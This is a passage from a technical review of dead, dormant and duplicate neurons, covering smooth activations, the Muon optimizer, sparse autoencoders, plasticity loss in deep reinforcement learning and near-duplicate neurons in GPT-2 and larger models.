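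Deleting filters that had died anyway barely affected accuracy in ResNet-18, but ResNet-50 lost accuracy because the method had silenced many filters that would otherwise have contributed something. So a large share of removable filters under heavy pressure does not mean that an ordinary run leaves the same share idle.

### Why smooth activation functions only weaken the trap

The slopes of GELU and SiLU are almost never exactly zero, so a neuron with a negative pre-activation still gets some gradient. The table gives the slope f′(z) at several pre-activations.

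| Pre-activation z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.088 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.000007 | −0.027 |
| −10 | 0 | about 0 | −0.0004 |

The neuron in the worked example, with pre-activations between −3 and −2, would keep about 9% of its normal gradient under SiLU and between 1% and 9% under GELU. A GELU neuron with pre-activations around −10 is effectively dead.

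The sign of the slope is a further difficulty. Both curves dip below zero and then climb back towards zero as z becomes more negative, so their slopes are negative to the left of the dip. Suppose the loss would fall if a neuron's activation were higher. If its pre-activation z is positive, gradient descent raises z. At z = −3, the activation is slightly below zero, and gradient descent raises it by making z even more negative, which moves the neuron further from the range where it is active. The neuron moves back towards the dip only when a more negative activation would lower the loss.

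In a gated block, each hidden value is f(g·x) × (u·x). The gradient for g contains the factor f′(g·x), and the gradient for u contains f(g·x). When g·x is far below zero on all inputs, both factors are close to zero, so g and u receive almost no gradient.

Leaky ReLU avoids the reversed sign because it multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested their pruning method on a ResNet-18 with this function, treating a filter as almost dead if its pre-activations were negative throughout a large batch. The method again did better than other ways of removing whole filters with Adam, and about as well with stochastic gradient descent. A filter can apparently contribute very little even though it always has a gradient.

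### Starved rows under Muon

Dewulf and colleagues found dead neurons in models with gated, smooth activations, but these neurons had died in a different way. Their gradients were small but not zero, and the Muon optimizer turned them into equally small updates.

Muon processes the gradients for a whole weight matrix together. Let M be the running average of those gradients, with one row for each of m neurons and one column for each of n inputs. M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the strengths (singular values) of n separate directions, and U and V give the directions. Muon replaces all the strengths with 1, so its update is UVᵀ times the learning rate. This makes the update equally strong in every direction, but not equally large for every neuron.

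A neuron's leverage is the squared length of its row in U, which is also the squared length of its row in the update. The leverages add up to n, so the average is n/m. For a neuron whose row in M has length ε, Dewulf and colleagues prove that

leverage ≤ ε² ÷ (smallest singular value of M)²

The neuron's row in M equals its row in U multiplied by Σ and then by Vᵀ. Multiplying by Σ scales each entry by at least the smallest singular value, and multiplying by Vᵀ leaves the length unchanged, so the length of the row in M is at least the smallest singular value times the length of the row in U. Rearranging and squaring this inequality proves the bound.

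For example, suppose M has three neurons and two inputs, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0). Both singular values are close to 1, so the update is almost identical to M, and the third neuron moves a hundredth as far as the others. Its leverage is 0.0001, while the average is two thirds. Adam rescales each weight separately, so it would move the third neuron about as far as the others if that neuron's small gradient were steady.

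The bound is useful only when the smallest singular value is not tiny. If the rows were (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), the third neuron would be the only one with a gradient along the second input, and Muon would scale its update up to full strength. In a feed-forward block with several times as many neurons as inputs, few neurons have a gradient direction that no other neuron shares. When a matrix has at least as many columns as rows, each neuron can have its own direction, and then all the leverages equal 1.

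A starved neuron tends to stay starved. Its incoming weights hardly change, so its activation remains weak. The gradient for its outgoing weights scales with that activation, so they hardly change either, and small outgoing weights shrink the gradient for the incoming ones. Dewulf and colleagues found some evidence that outgoing weights are starved too, since their columns also received very uneven updates under Muon. They hypothesize that this is connected to the starved incoming rows.

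In their models, the two peaks in the distribution of leverage, near n/m and near zero, barely moved after some instability early in training. In a 1.1-billion-parameter model that used the square of ReLU, the neurons with the lowest leverage collapsed early and never recovered. The bound explains why Muon preserves such a gap, but not how the gap forms. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the sizes of the initial weights and the model have a large influence.

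### Does equalizing the updates help?

If neurons die because their updates are unequal, giving every row of the update the same length should keep them alive. Dewulf and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, both only for matrices with more rows than columns. U-NorMuon computes Muon's update and then rescales every row to the same length. The rescaling disturbs Muon's evening-out of the directions, because the columns are no longer exactly perpendicular. Aurora alternates two or three times between equalizing the rows and evening out the directions, and comes close to satisfying both conditions.

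Both methods prevented neuron death in every experiment. In a 340-million-parameter model, U-NorMuon also lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.591 to 2.561. NorMuon, an older method that rescales the rows of every matrix using a running average of their lengths, reached 2.577. Aurora's advantage over Muon was larger in models with wider feed-forward blocks, as one would expect if Muon wastes more neurons in wider layers.

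The benchmark results are less clear. The researchers scored each model on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. One of these, MMLU, consists of four-option exam questions, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Optimizer | Average, 340M model | Average, 1.1B model | MMLU, 1.1B model | Average without MMLU, 1.1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 59.7 |
| NorMuon | 45.7 | 55.1 | 30.1 | 58.7 |
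| U-NorMuon | 45.8 | 55.5 | 29.1 | 59.3 |
| Aurora | 46.4 | 57.2 | 38.8 | 59.8 |

At the larger size, U-NorMuon scored half a point lower than Muon on average, even though it eliminated the dead neurons. Aurora scored 1.2 points higher than Muon, almost entirely because of MMLU. On the other seven tests its average was only 0.1 points higher, and it scored below Muon on two, ARC-Easy (67.9 against 70.6) and LAMBADA (54.5 against 55.7). At the smaller size it also scored below Muon on ARC-Easy and on MMLU, where every model was close to chance.

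Aurora changes the updates of healthy neurons as well as starved ones, so even the large gain on MMLU can't be attributed to revived neurons alone. The results are good evidence that unequal updates cause this kind of death, since equalizing the updates removed it, but much weaker evidence that the dead neurons made the models less capable.

### Reviving dead units in sparse autoencoders

Units in sparse autoencoders die so often that designers usually include a way to revive them. A sparse autoencoder computes many hidden units from a language model's activations, sets most of them to zero and reconstructs the activations from the rest. When a unit is silent, the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, just as they are for a silent ReLU neuron.

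Many designs also use a TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest units on each input. A unit with a positive pre-activation can then be dead if other units always outrank it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tracks both kinds of death. Neither kind of dead unit gets a gradient for its incoming weights, but they differ in how they can recover.

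Units that TopK had excluded recovered within about 200,000 training steps without intervention, because training lowered the activations of live units and the dead ones moved up in the ranking. Units with negative pre-activations recovered only through changes in a bias. Live units must share this bias, since a dead unit's own bias gets no gradient. When the experimenters froze the shared bias, the units with negative pre-activations stayed dead, while those excluded by TopK recovered almost as before. The weakening of live units also pushed some of their pre-activations below zero, so the share of units with negative pre-activations rose during the same 200,000 steps.

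Without a revival mechanism, most units in a large autoencoder can be dead. *Size Doesn't Matter* reports that after training on 50 million tokens, a standard autoencoder design had 61% to 83% dead units across three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) proposes a design that scores units by the direction of the input, not its size. This design lowered the three figures to between 28% and 72%. With the usual revival mechanism on, both designs had almost no dead units.

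That mechanism is an auxiliary loss, an extra term that training minimizes alongside the main one. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes one version. Let e be the reconstruction error, the part of the original activations that the live units do not reconstruct. The method selects the highest-scoring units among those that have not fired for a set number of steps and uses their pre-activations to compute an estimate ê of e. The extra term is the squared length of e − ê. Because the estimate uses pre-activations directly, without a ReLU or competition from live units, the dead units receive a gradient that pushes them towards reconstructing what the live units miss.

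This fails if the auxiliary calculation includes a ReLU, because a unit with a negative pre-activation then contributes zero to ê and again gets no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) demonstrates this on artificial data with units whose pre-activations stay negative throughout. Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU gave the same units a nonzero gradient and avoided the large responses that came from using raw negative values.

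*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that an auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead units from 2,713 to 38 in autoencoders with 9,216 units, of which 64 could be active at once. The autoencoders were trained on numerical summaries of medical texts. The result varied considerably across the three runs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 116 around the 38. Without the auxiliary loss, raising the limit on active units from 64 to 256 cut the number of dead units to 374.

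*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, reports that dead units persisted in designs that allowed only about 15 active units per input, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of these units still fired occasionally, but at intervals far longer than the window used to define death. The paper attributes their persistence to training having settled into a poor solution.

Keeping more units alive does not always produce a better reconstruction. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* compares TopK with a design that uses adjustable penalties to spread activity over more units, with no auxiliary loss in either. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 units and about 128 active per input, 39.3% of the new design's units were dead, against 80.3% for TopK. But the new design explained 47% of the variation in the model's activations, against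 66% for TopK. With about 32 active units, 55.4% of its units were dead, against 88.0% for TopK, and it explained 20% of the variation, against 51%.

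## Why do dormant neurons build up in deep reinforcement learning?

In the image classifiers that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained, the number of dead neurons rose early and then levelled off. In deep reinforcement learning, the number of dormant neurons often keeps rising throughout training. The best-supported explanation is that the network trains towards targets that keep changing. Researchers disagree about how much harm dormant neurons do, and some think they are only a symptom of whatever stops an agent from learning.

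### Targets that move

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. Value-based methods train a network to estimate each action's Q-value, which is the total future reward that would follow the action, with later rewards counting slightly less. DQN (deep Q-network), the agent in most of the experiments below, takes the screen of an Atari game as input and outputs one Q-value for each available move.

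Nobody knows the correct Q-values in advance, so the training program builds a target from what the agent experienced:

target = reward + 0.99 × highest Q-value in the next situation

Suppose a move earns a reward of 1, the network estimates the best Q-value in the next situation at 10, and the discount factor is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. If later training raises the estimate to 14, the target becomes 14.86, although the game has not changed. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes at intervals, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes and then jump.

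The agent stores its experience in a buffer, which holds a million steps in these experiments, and trains on random batches from it. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per step of new experience. DQN's default is 0.25, or one update for every four steps. A higher ratio allows more training on the same amount of experience, which matters when experience is hard to collect, but it often makes agents perform worse.

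### Shuffled labels and recorded games

Sokar and colleagues first counted dead neurons, those with a dormancy score of zero. The share of dormant neurons rose steadily as DQN trained on two games, Demon Attack and Asterix. It also rose in DrQ(ε), a value-based agent designed to learn from little experience, and in soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC controls simulated robots with two kinds of network, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions.

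To find the cause, researchers trained an ordinary image classifier, a small network, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for 100 passes through the data. When the labels stayed correct, the number of dormant neurons fell. When the researchers shuffled the labels every 20 passes, the number rose, with a sharp jump at each shuffle. The photographs were the same in both runs, so the changing labels must have caused the difference.

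A reinforcement learning agent's inputs also change during training, because it sees different screens as its play changes. Sokar and colleagues removed this change by training agents on a fixed dataset of recorded play, but the share of dormant neurons still rose. When they also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, the share fell. They concluded that moving targets are the primary source of dormant neurons and that changing inputs are not a major one. Random targets differ from real ones in other ways besides being fixed, so this comparison alone would not be conclusive, but the experiment with shuffled labels supports the same conclusion.

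Changing targets could silence neurons through oversized steps like the one in the previous section. When the targets change, a network that has fitted the old ones has large errors, and so large gradients. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) tracked a small network just after its random labels changed and found a marked increase in dead units, followed by a calmer period in which some of them recovered. If the targets kept changing before the recovery was complete, the number of dead units would grow over time.

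The learning rate seems to matter. At a replay ratio of 1, Sokar and colleagues cut it to a quarter of its usual value, which reduced the number of dormant neurons and improved the scores, but the dormant share was still high.

### Do dormant neurons recover, and does the agent miss them?

Sokar and colleagues found that the dormant neurons in DQN's second-to-last layer increasingly overlapped with those that had been dormant earlier in training. They used the same overlap measure as Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, which can overstate how permanent dormancy is, so their pruning test is more informative. They deleted every neuron they found dormant during training, and the agent played as well as before. Deleting dormant neurons from SAC every 200,000 steps did not hurt its performance either.

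Higher replay ratios produced more dormant neurons, and agents with more dormant neurons scored lower. A higher ratio means more gradient updates for the same experience, so moving targets and noisy steps have more chances to silence neurons. When Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of DQN's layers, the dormant share stayed about the same, much as the share of silent neurons did in the first layer of Wild and Anderson's transformer. Leaky ReLU lowered the number of dormant neurons only slightly.

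The agent plays equally well without its dormant neurons, but they might still make it harder for the network to learn something new. To test this, Sokar and colleagues took a network with many dormant neurons, which had trained on Demon Attack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1. They trained it to reproduce the outputs of a different agent that played the game well. A freshly initialized network improved steadily on this task, but the previously trained network got worse, and its number of dormant neurons kept rising.

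This shows that the used network had lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning, but not that dormant neurons were responsible. Forty million frames of training change a network in other ways too. For example, its weights may have grown, or its features may have become specialized to its old estimates.

### Recycling dormant neurons

Sokar and colleagues designed a method called ReDo (recycling dormant neurons) to put these neurons back to work. For DQN, it interrupts training every 1,000 steps and does the following:

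1. Run a batch of 64 stored experiences through the network and compute each neuron's dormancy score.
2. Select every neuron whose score is at or below the threshold τ.
3. Replace the incoming weights of the selected neurons with new random values, drawn from the same distribution as at the start of training.
4. Set their outgoing weights to zero.

Resetting a neuron with a score of zero does not change the output, because its activation was zero before the reset and its outgoing weights are zero after it. At τ = 0.1, the neuron may have been contributing a little. For example, if its average activation is 0.05 in a layer where the average is 1, and it has an outgoing weight of 0.4, the reset removes an average contribution of 0.02.

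Because the score is an average, ReDo could also erase a neuron that fires strongly on rare inputs. The percentage of dormant neurons was about the same for batches of 32 to 1,024 experiences, but that does not rule out such neurons.

A recycled neuron can learn again because its new incoming weights make it fire on some inputs. Its outgoing weights start at zero, but they receive a gradient when the neuron fires. Once they are nonzero, the incoming weights receive a gradient too. Sokar and colleagues also tried random outgoing weights, but these abruptly changed the network's output and lowered the scores.

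They tested ReDo on 17 Atari games, with five runs per game, and tuned its settings on five of the games. They measured scores relative to human players and averaged the middle half of the results. Each run lasted 10 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, to limit the computation that high replay ratios require. DQN's performance collapsed as they raised the replay ratio from 0.25 to 2, but adding ReDo prevented the collapse and let the agent benefit from higher ratios.

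The same pattern held with a larger residual network and with DrQ(ε) on 26 games with ten runs each. At a replay ratio of 1, ReDo also beat both weight decay and periodic resets of the second-to-last layer. An agent with ReDo at a replay ratio of 1 and 2.5 million frames of play performed nearly as well as one at a ratio of 0.25 with 10 million frames. Both received the same number of updates, but the first used a quarter of the experience.

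The choice of neurons mattered. Performance collapsed when Sokar and colleagues recycled the same number of neurons at random, or the most active ones.

ReDo did not improve SAC on four simulated robots, but weight decay and full resets made the agent worse in most cases. Sokar and colleagues suspected that the networks were larger than these tasks required, so they tested smaller ones on one robot, a four-legged "ant". At half the usual width, the average score was 3,964 without ReDo and 4,472 with it. At a quarter of the usual width, the scores were 2,016 and 2,115. Both gains are smaller than the reported variation between runs (up to ±953), so they are weak evidence that recycling helps when capacity is scarce.

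### Gradient-based measures of dormancy

The networks in these experiments were mostly simple. Liu and colleagues tested ReDo on BRO-net, a newer design with layer normalization and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. On a task in which a simulated dog learns to walk, ReDo missed many neurons that received almost no gradient and reset many that were still learning.

They give three reasons why activations mislead in such networks. In a residual block, the value after the addition combines a neuron's output with the value that bypassed it. If the neuron contributes 0.01 and the bypass carries 2, the sum is 2.01, and the neuron looks active although it does almost nothing. Normalization also rescales values, so a neuron's measured activation no longer reflects its own behaviour. And with activation functions other than ReLU, a small or negative activation does not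 mean that the neuron has stopped learning.

Their alternative, GraMa, has the same form as the dormancy score but replaces activations with gradients:

score = (average size of the neuron's gradient) ÷ (layer's average of the same figure)

A neuron is inactive if its score is at or below a threshold. In a plain ReLU network, a dead neuron gets no gradient, so GraMa also flags neurons with a dormancy score of zero. As a result, resetting neurons based on GraMa (ReGraMa) worked about as well as resetting them based on activations in a simple ReLU network that learned CIFAR-100 image classes in stages.

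On BRO-net, ReGraMa scored higher than ReDo and left fewer neurons inactive across four difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, with four runs each. When Liu and colleagues doubled the depth of the network, ReDo made the agent worse, while ReGraMa still improved it. When they replaced ReLU with sigmoid or tanh in SAC, SAC with ReDo sometimes scored lower than SAC without any resets.

Liu and colleagues followed 1,000 neurons that GraMa had flagged as inactive early in training, and none rose above the threshold again. Pruning the neurons that GraMa identified lowered performance less than pruning those that the dormancy score identified, which suggests that the gradient is the better guide to which neurons matter in this network.

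A small gradient is also ambiguous. As Dewulf and colleagues noted in their study of Muon, a neuron can receive little gradient because it is already well trained. GraMa has no second condition to exclude such neurons, so ReGraMa may sometimes reset them.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use another measure in *Stagnant Neuron*, which studies teams of agents that learn to cooperate. In the methods they tested, each agent estimates its own values and a "mixing network" combines them into a value for the team. They divide the size of a neuron's gradient by the size of its incoming weights, average this ratio over time, and call the neuron stagnant if the result is below a quarter of the layer's average.

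The division matters because the same gradient changes a large weight proportionally much less than a small one. A stagnant neuron can be highly active while its weights barely change. In a simple game, two agents learned five tasks and then returned to the first, where they performed worse than they had originally. By then, the average gradient was close to zero and the weights were large.

Liu, Gao and colleagues also created stagnant neurons by altering gradients without changing the network's outputs, and learning got worse as the number of these neurons increased. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, because the researchers controlled the number directly. But the result is close to true by construction, since neurons that barely update are bound to slow learning. ReDo was ineffective against stagnant neurons.

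Qin, Ma and colleagues had found dormant neurons alongside over-active ones in the same kind of network (*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization*). Their remedy, ReBorn, moves weights from over-active neurons to dormant ones.

### Sparse networks

Changing the network before training starts can prevent much of the problem. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) set randomly chosen weights to zero before training and kept them there throughout, which removes connections but not whole neurons. They used SimBa, a recent architecture with residual connections and normalization, on the hardest simulated-robot tasks in a standard benchmark.

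The dense networks stayed healthy at the default size of about 4.5 million weights. At about 109 million, the share of dormant neurons in the dense critic rose during training, its gradients collapsed, and the agent performed worse than a smaller one. Large sparse networks avoided both problems and, on some tasks, scored up to 40% higher than dense networks of the same size. Deleting most of the default-sized network's weights hurt its performance.

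Ma and colleagues then reset the networks during training to check whether the networks had lost plasticity. Resets greatly improved the large dense network, which suggests that it had become unable to learn. Resets did not help the large sparse network and may have harmed it slightly.

Deleting weights changed the number of dormant neurons, but the sparse networks also had smaller weights overall, more varied internal features, and less conflict between the gradients from different examples. Any of these could explain the higher scores.

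Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) separated some of these factors in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on several small grid-world tasks at once, using three architectures: a shared network with a separate output for each task, a mixture of experts, and MOORE, which forces its experts to represent different things. Gradual pruning deletes the smallest weights during training, while SET repeatedly replaces some connections with new ones, keeping the total constant. The table shows the final scores on five tasks, where 1 is the maximum reward.

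| Method | Shared network | Mixture of experts | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, no intervention | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Gradual pruning | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| SET | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| ReDo | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Layer normalization | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

In the shared network, pruning, SET and ReDo all improved the score and reduced dormancy. In MOORE, SET reduced dormancy but lowered the score. Layer normalization reduced dormancy to very low levels but gave by far the worst scores in every column. Todorov and colleagues found that the effective rank of the layer-normalized network, a measure of how many independent patterns a layer can represent, had fallen sharply. Nearly every neuron was active, but the neurons represented much the same things. A low dormant count is therefore not a reliable sign of a healthy network.

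### Do dormant neurons cause the loss of plasticity?

The clearest evidence that dormant neurons build up comes from supervised learning on long sequences of tasks. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a network learned to classify handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled into a new random order for each task. With a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of its units were dead after 800 tasks, and its performance declined. Methods that kept units from dying significantly reduced the decline.

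*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) supports this with a correlation across many settings. It varied the slope of activation functions for negative inputs. Networks with fewer than about 8% dead units reached accuracies of 27–33%, while those with more than 25% dead units reached 20% or lower. The correlation between dead units and accuracy was −0.51, so dead units account for roughly a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Gradient size had a negligible correlation with accuracy (−0.11).

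Other studies find that the relationship between dead units and performance depends on the setting or disappears after controlling for another factor. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that both dead units and the size of the weights correlated with reward in agents that learn only from the experience of their current policy. When the researchers put both into one statistical model of training performance, only the size of the weights remained significant, so dead units may have correlated with reward only because they tended to occur alongside large weights. In a model of test performance, only dead units were significant.

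*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) argued against single-cause explanations by constructing learning problems in which each proposed cause could correlate either positively or negatively with plasticity. For example, networks with more inactive units were better at learning new tasks in some problems and worse in others. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that no explanation it surveyed, including dormant neurons, was sufficient in every setting.

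Networks can also lose plasticity without dormant neurons. A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is positive on every input still passes gradients, but its output is linear in its inputs. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* calls these neurons "zombie units", and a network with too many of them can represent only simple functions. *SingularClip* (2026) lists dormant neurons as one of three recently described mechanisms of plasticity loss. The other two are gradients from earlier tasks that conflict with the current one, and weights that grow so large that each update changes them by only a small fraction.

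*Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2026) treats dormancy as a symptom of some neurons getting stuck when the task changes. On this account, the best weights for an old task are often a poor local optimum for a new one. The rest of the network adjusts to cancel the stuck neurons' outputs, which shows up as dormancy. If so, a network trained on one task should learn a new one badly when the two are similar, and normally when they are very different.

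He tested this with networks that had trained for 20 million steps to estimate values for a simulated running robot. The new task was to predict the output of a fixed formula with 17 inputs. A network with a high proportion of dormant neurons learned it as well as a freshly initialized one.

This conflicts with the idea that dormant neurons always impair learning, but it is weak evidence that the network's full capacity was intact, because the formula may have been easy enough for the remaining live neurons. In another of He's comparisons, an agent with ReLU had more dormant neurons than one with no activation function and learned faster. That result is even less informative, because removing the activation function makes the whole network linear, which changes much more than dormancy.

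In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot for 400 million steps, changing the ground friction every 20 million, with 15 seeds per method. With the Adam optimizer alone, the dormant share rose steadily and accelerated after 200–300 million steps, about when the agent's performance declined. This timing is a reason to suspect that dormancy contributes to the decline, but the experiment also suggests that reducing dormancy may not be enough to prevent it.

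A collapse here means a fall of at least 8,000 points from an earlier peak that lasts at least 4 million steps. Every existing method in the comparison collapsed at least once, including continual backpropagation, which resets little-used neurons and kept the dormant share nearly flat. The proposed explanation is that full resets change the weights abruptly, which can cause spikes in the gradients, and that an agent whose behavior changes suddenly also collects different data to learn from.

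Their method, CPR, moves each neuron only part of the way towards a fresh start:

new incoming weights = (1 − r) × old weights + r × fresh random weights

It also multiplies the outgoing weights by 1 − r. Neurons with a below-average gradient get the largest r, and r shrinks as the gradient grows. CPR was the only method with no collapses in any of the 15 runs. On a sequence of simplified Atari games, its score averaged 75.6 over training, against 68.0 for ReDo and 54.9 for Adam alone. ReDo's advantage over Adam on the Atari games supports recycling, but on a sequence of robot-arm tasks ReDo finished at 0.137, below Adam's 0.167, despite a higher average over training.

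Overall, the evidence suggests that dormant neurons play a limited part in causing networks to lose their ability to learn. A network made up mostly of dead neurons cannot learn, and preventing neurons from dying helps in some settings. But when a moderate share of neurons is dormant, that share poorly predicts whether the network can still learn, because large weights, linear units and repetitive features can also impair learning.

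### Why gradient descent does not preserve capacity for later

Whichever view of dormancy is right, ReDo's results show a limit of gradient descent. With τ = 0, recycling a dormant neuron doesn't change the network's output on the sampled inputs, so the loss on them stays the same. The original and recycled networks differ only in how they will respond to later updates. Because their loss is the same, the gradient doesn't steer training toward the network that can learn more. It doesn't steer training toward deleting the neuron either, since that would also leave the loss unchanged.

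The loss on a batch depends only on the network's current outputs and the current targets, so it does not penalize the network for losing the ability to fit later targets. An agent can therefore play well with hundreds of dormant neurons and then struggle when its targets change. To keep capacity available for later tasks, engineers have to add something, such as resets, sparse connections or a different loss.

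Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, identify a related problem in how agents weight their experience. They treat training as a series of rounds, each starting from the weights that minimized the previous round's loss. At those weights, the old data produce no gradient if the targets have not moved. Only the newest episode does, and its gradient is weighted by its share of the buffer, which is 1/k after k episodes. The network therefore adjusts to new experience more and more slowly.

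The calculation is exact only for the last step of an episode, where the target is just the reward. At earlier steps, moving targets add a second term to the gradient. Sokar and colleagues found that moving targets were the most important factor in dormancy. Wu and colleagues counteract the shrinking gradient by sampling recent experience more often, with a weight that falls linearly with age, which improved learning on Atari games and simulated robots.

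*Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by slowly increasing the scale of the rewards. If rewards grow by 2% every 100,000 steps, the same reward is about 7.2 times as large after 10 million steps. This growth keeps the errors, and so the gradients, from fading as the agent improves, and it gives recent experience more influence than older experience. Reward inflation improved DQN's performance by 11.5% on 30 Atari games and SAC's by 18.5% on eight simulated-robot tasks.

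It also reduced the number of dormant neurons. If oversized steps were the only cause of dormancy, the larger gradients should have silenced more neurons. Lee and colleagues say only that the reduction may have contributed to the better scores, because the extra weight on recent experience could explain the gains by itself.

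## Do trained networks contain duplicate neurons?

Neurons with identical weights seem to be rare in trained language models. Neurons that fire on nearly the same inputs are much more common, but most of them are not similar enough for one to replace another without hurting the model's performance.

### Merging neurons that are almost equal

If two neurons in a layer have equal incoming weights and biases, one of them can replace both once its outgoing weight becomes the sum a₁ + a₂. Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how far the output can move when the incoming weights are only close:

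(change in output)² ≤ a₂² × |w₁ − w₂|² × |x|²

Here a₂ is the outgoing weight of the removed neuron, the bars denote length, and w includes the bias. If a₂ is 0.5, the difference between the two incoming weight vectors has length 0.1, and the input has length 2, then the merger changes the output by at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1.

One pruning method finds similar neurons without using any data. For every pair in a layer, it computes a₂² × |w₁ − w₂|², where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' incoming weights and a₂ is the second neuron's outgoing weight. It merges the pair with the smallest value, then repeats. For ReLU neurons, it first rescales each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and multiplies its outgoing weights by the original length, so a neuron whose incoming weights are 0.9 times another's counts as a match.

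They tested it on a small classifier of handwritten digits with 500 neurons in its main hidden layer. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, which was 99.06% before pruning.

| Neurons removed | Merging similar neurons | Deleting those with the smallest weights | Deleting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 97.81% |
| 420 | 98.35% | 96.50% | 91.37% |
| 470 | 94.18% | 62.06% | 69.82% |

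Srinivas and Babu's method broke down on a 20-neuron spam classifier when they did not add the deleted neurons' outgoing weights to those of the surviving neurons, so with the weights added, the surviving neurons were supplying part of the deleted neurons' contribution to the output.

This doesn't mean that 420 of the 500 neurons were copies. A neuron with tiny outgoing weights also gets a low score, whatever its incoming weights. Deleting 300 neurons at random reduced performance by only 1.25 points, which suggests the layer was far larger than the task required.

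### Neurons that fire alike in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues found apparent duplicates while studying GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They compared versions trained from different random starting weights, looking for "universal" neurons that fire on the same inputs in all of them. In a medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed their test. Many of these had near-duplicates within the same model. Several neurons would respond to the same word or letter, and 105 responded to the marker that opens a text.

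The 105 are less alike than they sound. Suppose two neurons both output 50 on the opening marker of every 512-token text, and unrelated values with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the other 511 tokens. Their correlation is 0.99 because the marker accounts for nearly all of the variation. They do duplicate each other at the marker, however. The input there is always the same, so all such neurons in a layer together add one fixed list of numbers, which a single neuron could supply.

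The word neurons also differ in detail. A common word such as "on" can appear as four different tokens, depending on capitalization and whether a space precedes it. In some groups of near-duplicates, the neurons respond alike to these variants, and in others they do not.

Gurnee and colleagues then found the most similar neuron to each neuron by the angle between incoming weights, and separately by the angle between outgoing weights. Very few neurons were literal duplicates, even though the comparison ignores the length of the weight vectors and so would have caught neurons that were scaled versions of one another.

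They thought duplication puzzling, since one neuron with outgoing weights twice as long could do the work of two, and offered five possible explanations:

- Weight decay makes it cheaper to spread a computation over several neurons.
- Dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training, rewards having backups.
- The extra neurons were useful earlier in training and are now stuck.
- The neurons agree on common features but also respond to different rare ones.
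- The neurons form an ensemble, in which each computes the same feature with its own error and the errors partly cancel.

They doubted the dropout explanation themselves, because these models apply dropout to the output of the whole block rather than to individual neurons. The scarcity of matching weights favors the last two explanations. Averaging four neurons that estimate the same quantity with independent errors halves the typical error, but averaging four exact copies doesn't reduce it. An ensemble should therefore have similar activations and different weights, which is what they found. They saw a related pattern near the output, where many neurons raise or lower the probability of the same class of tokens, such as years.

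Under both of these explanations, the neurons are useful. Removing one member of an ensemble makes the estimate slightly noisier, and removing a neuron that also handles a rare feature loses that feature. The neurons would be idle if they were left over from earlier in training, but this is the one explanation that can't be tested by comparing weights.

Universal neurons had much more similar weights than the rest, so Gurnee and colleagues suspected that duplication is a small effect overall. All 105 marker neurons would make up about 0.1% of a network with 98,304 neurons.

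### Larger models

The smaller GPT-2 had a larger share of universal neurons (4.16%, against 1.23%) and more similar weights, so both might decline with size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the share of universal neurons declines, using models of up to 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of models and matched two neurons if each was the other's most correlated partner.

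The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. If near-duplicates remain concentrated among matched neurons, their share should also fall in larger models. The study cannot confirm this, because its matching rule hides duplicates within a model. If ten neurons in one model all resemble a single neuron in the other, only the closest counts as a match.

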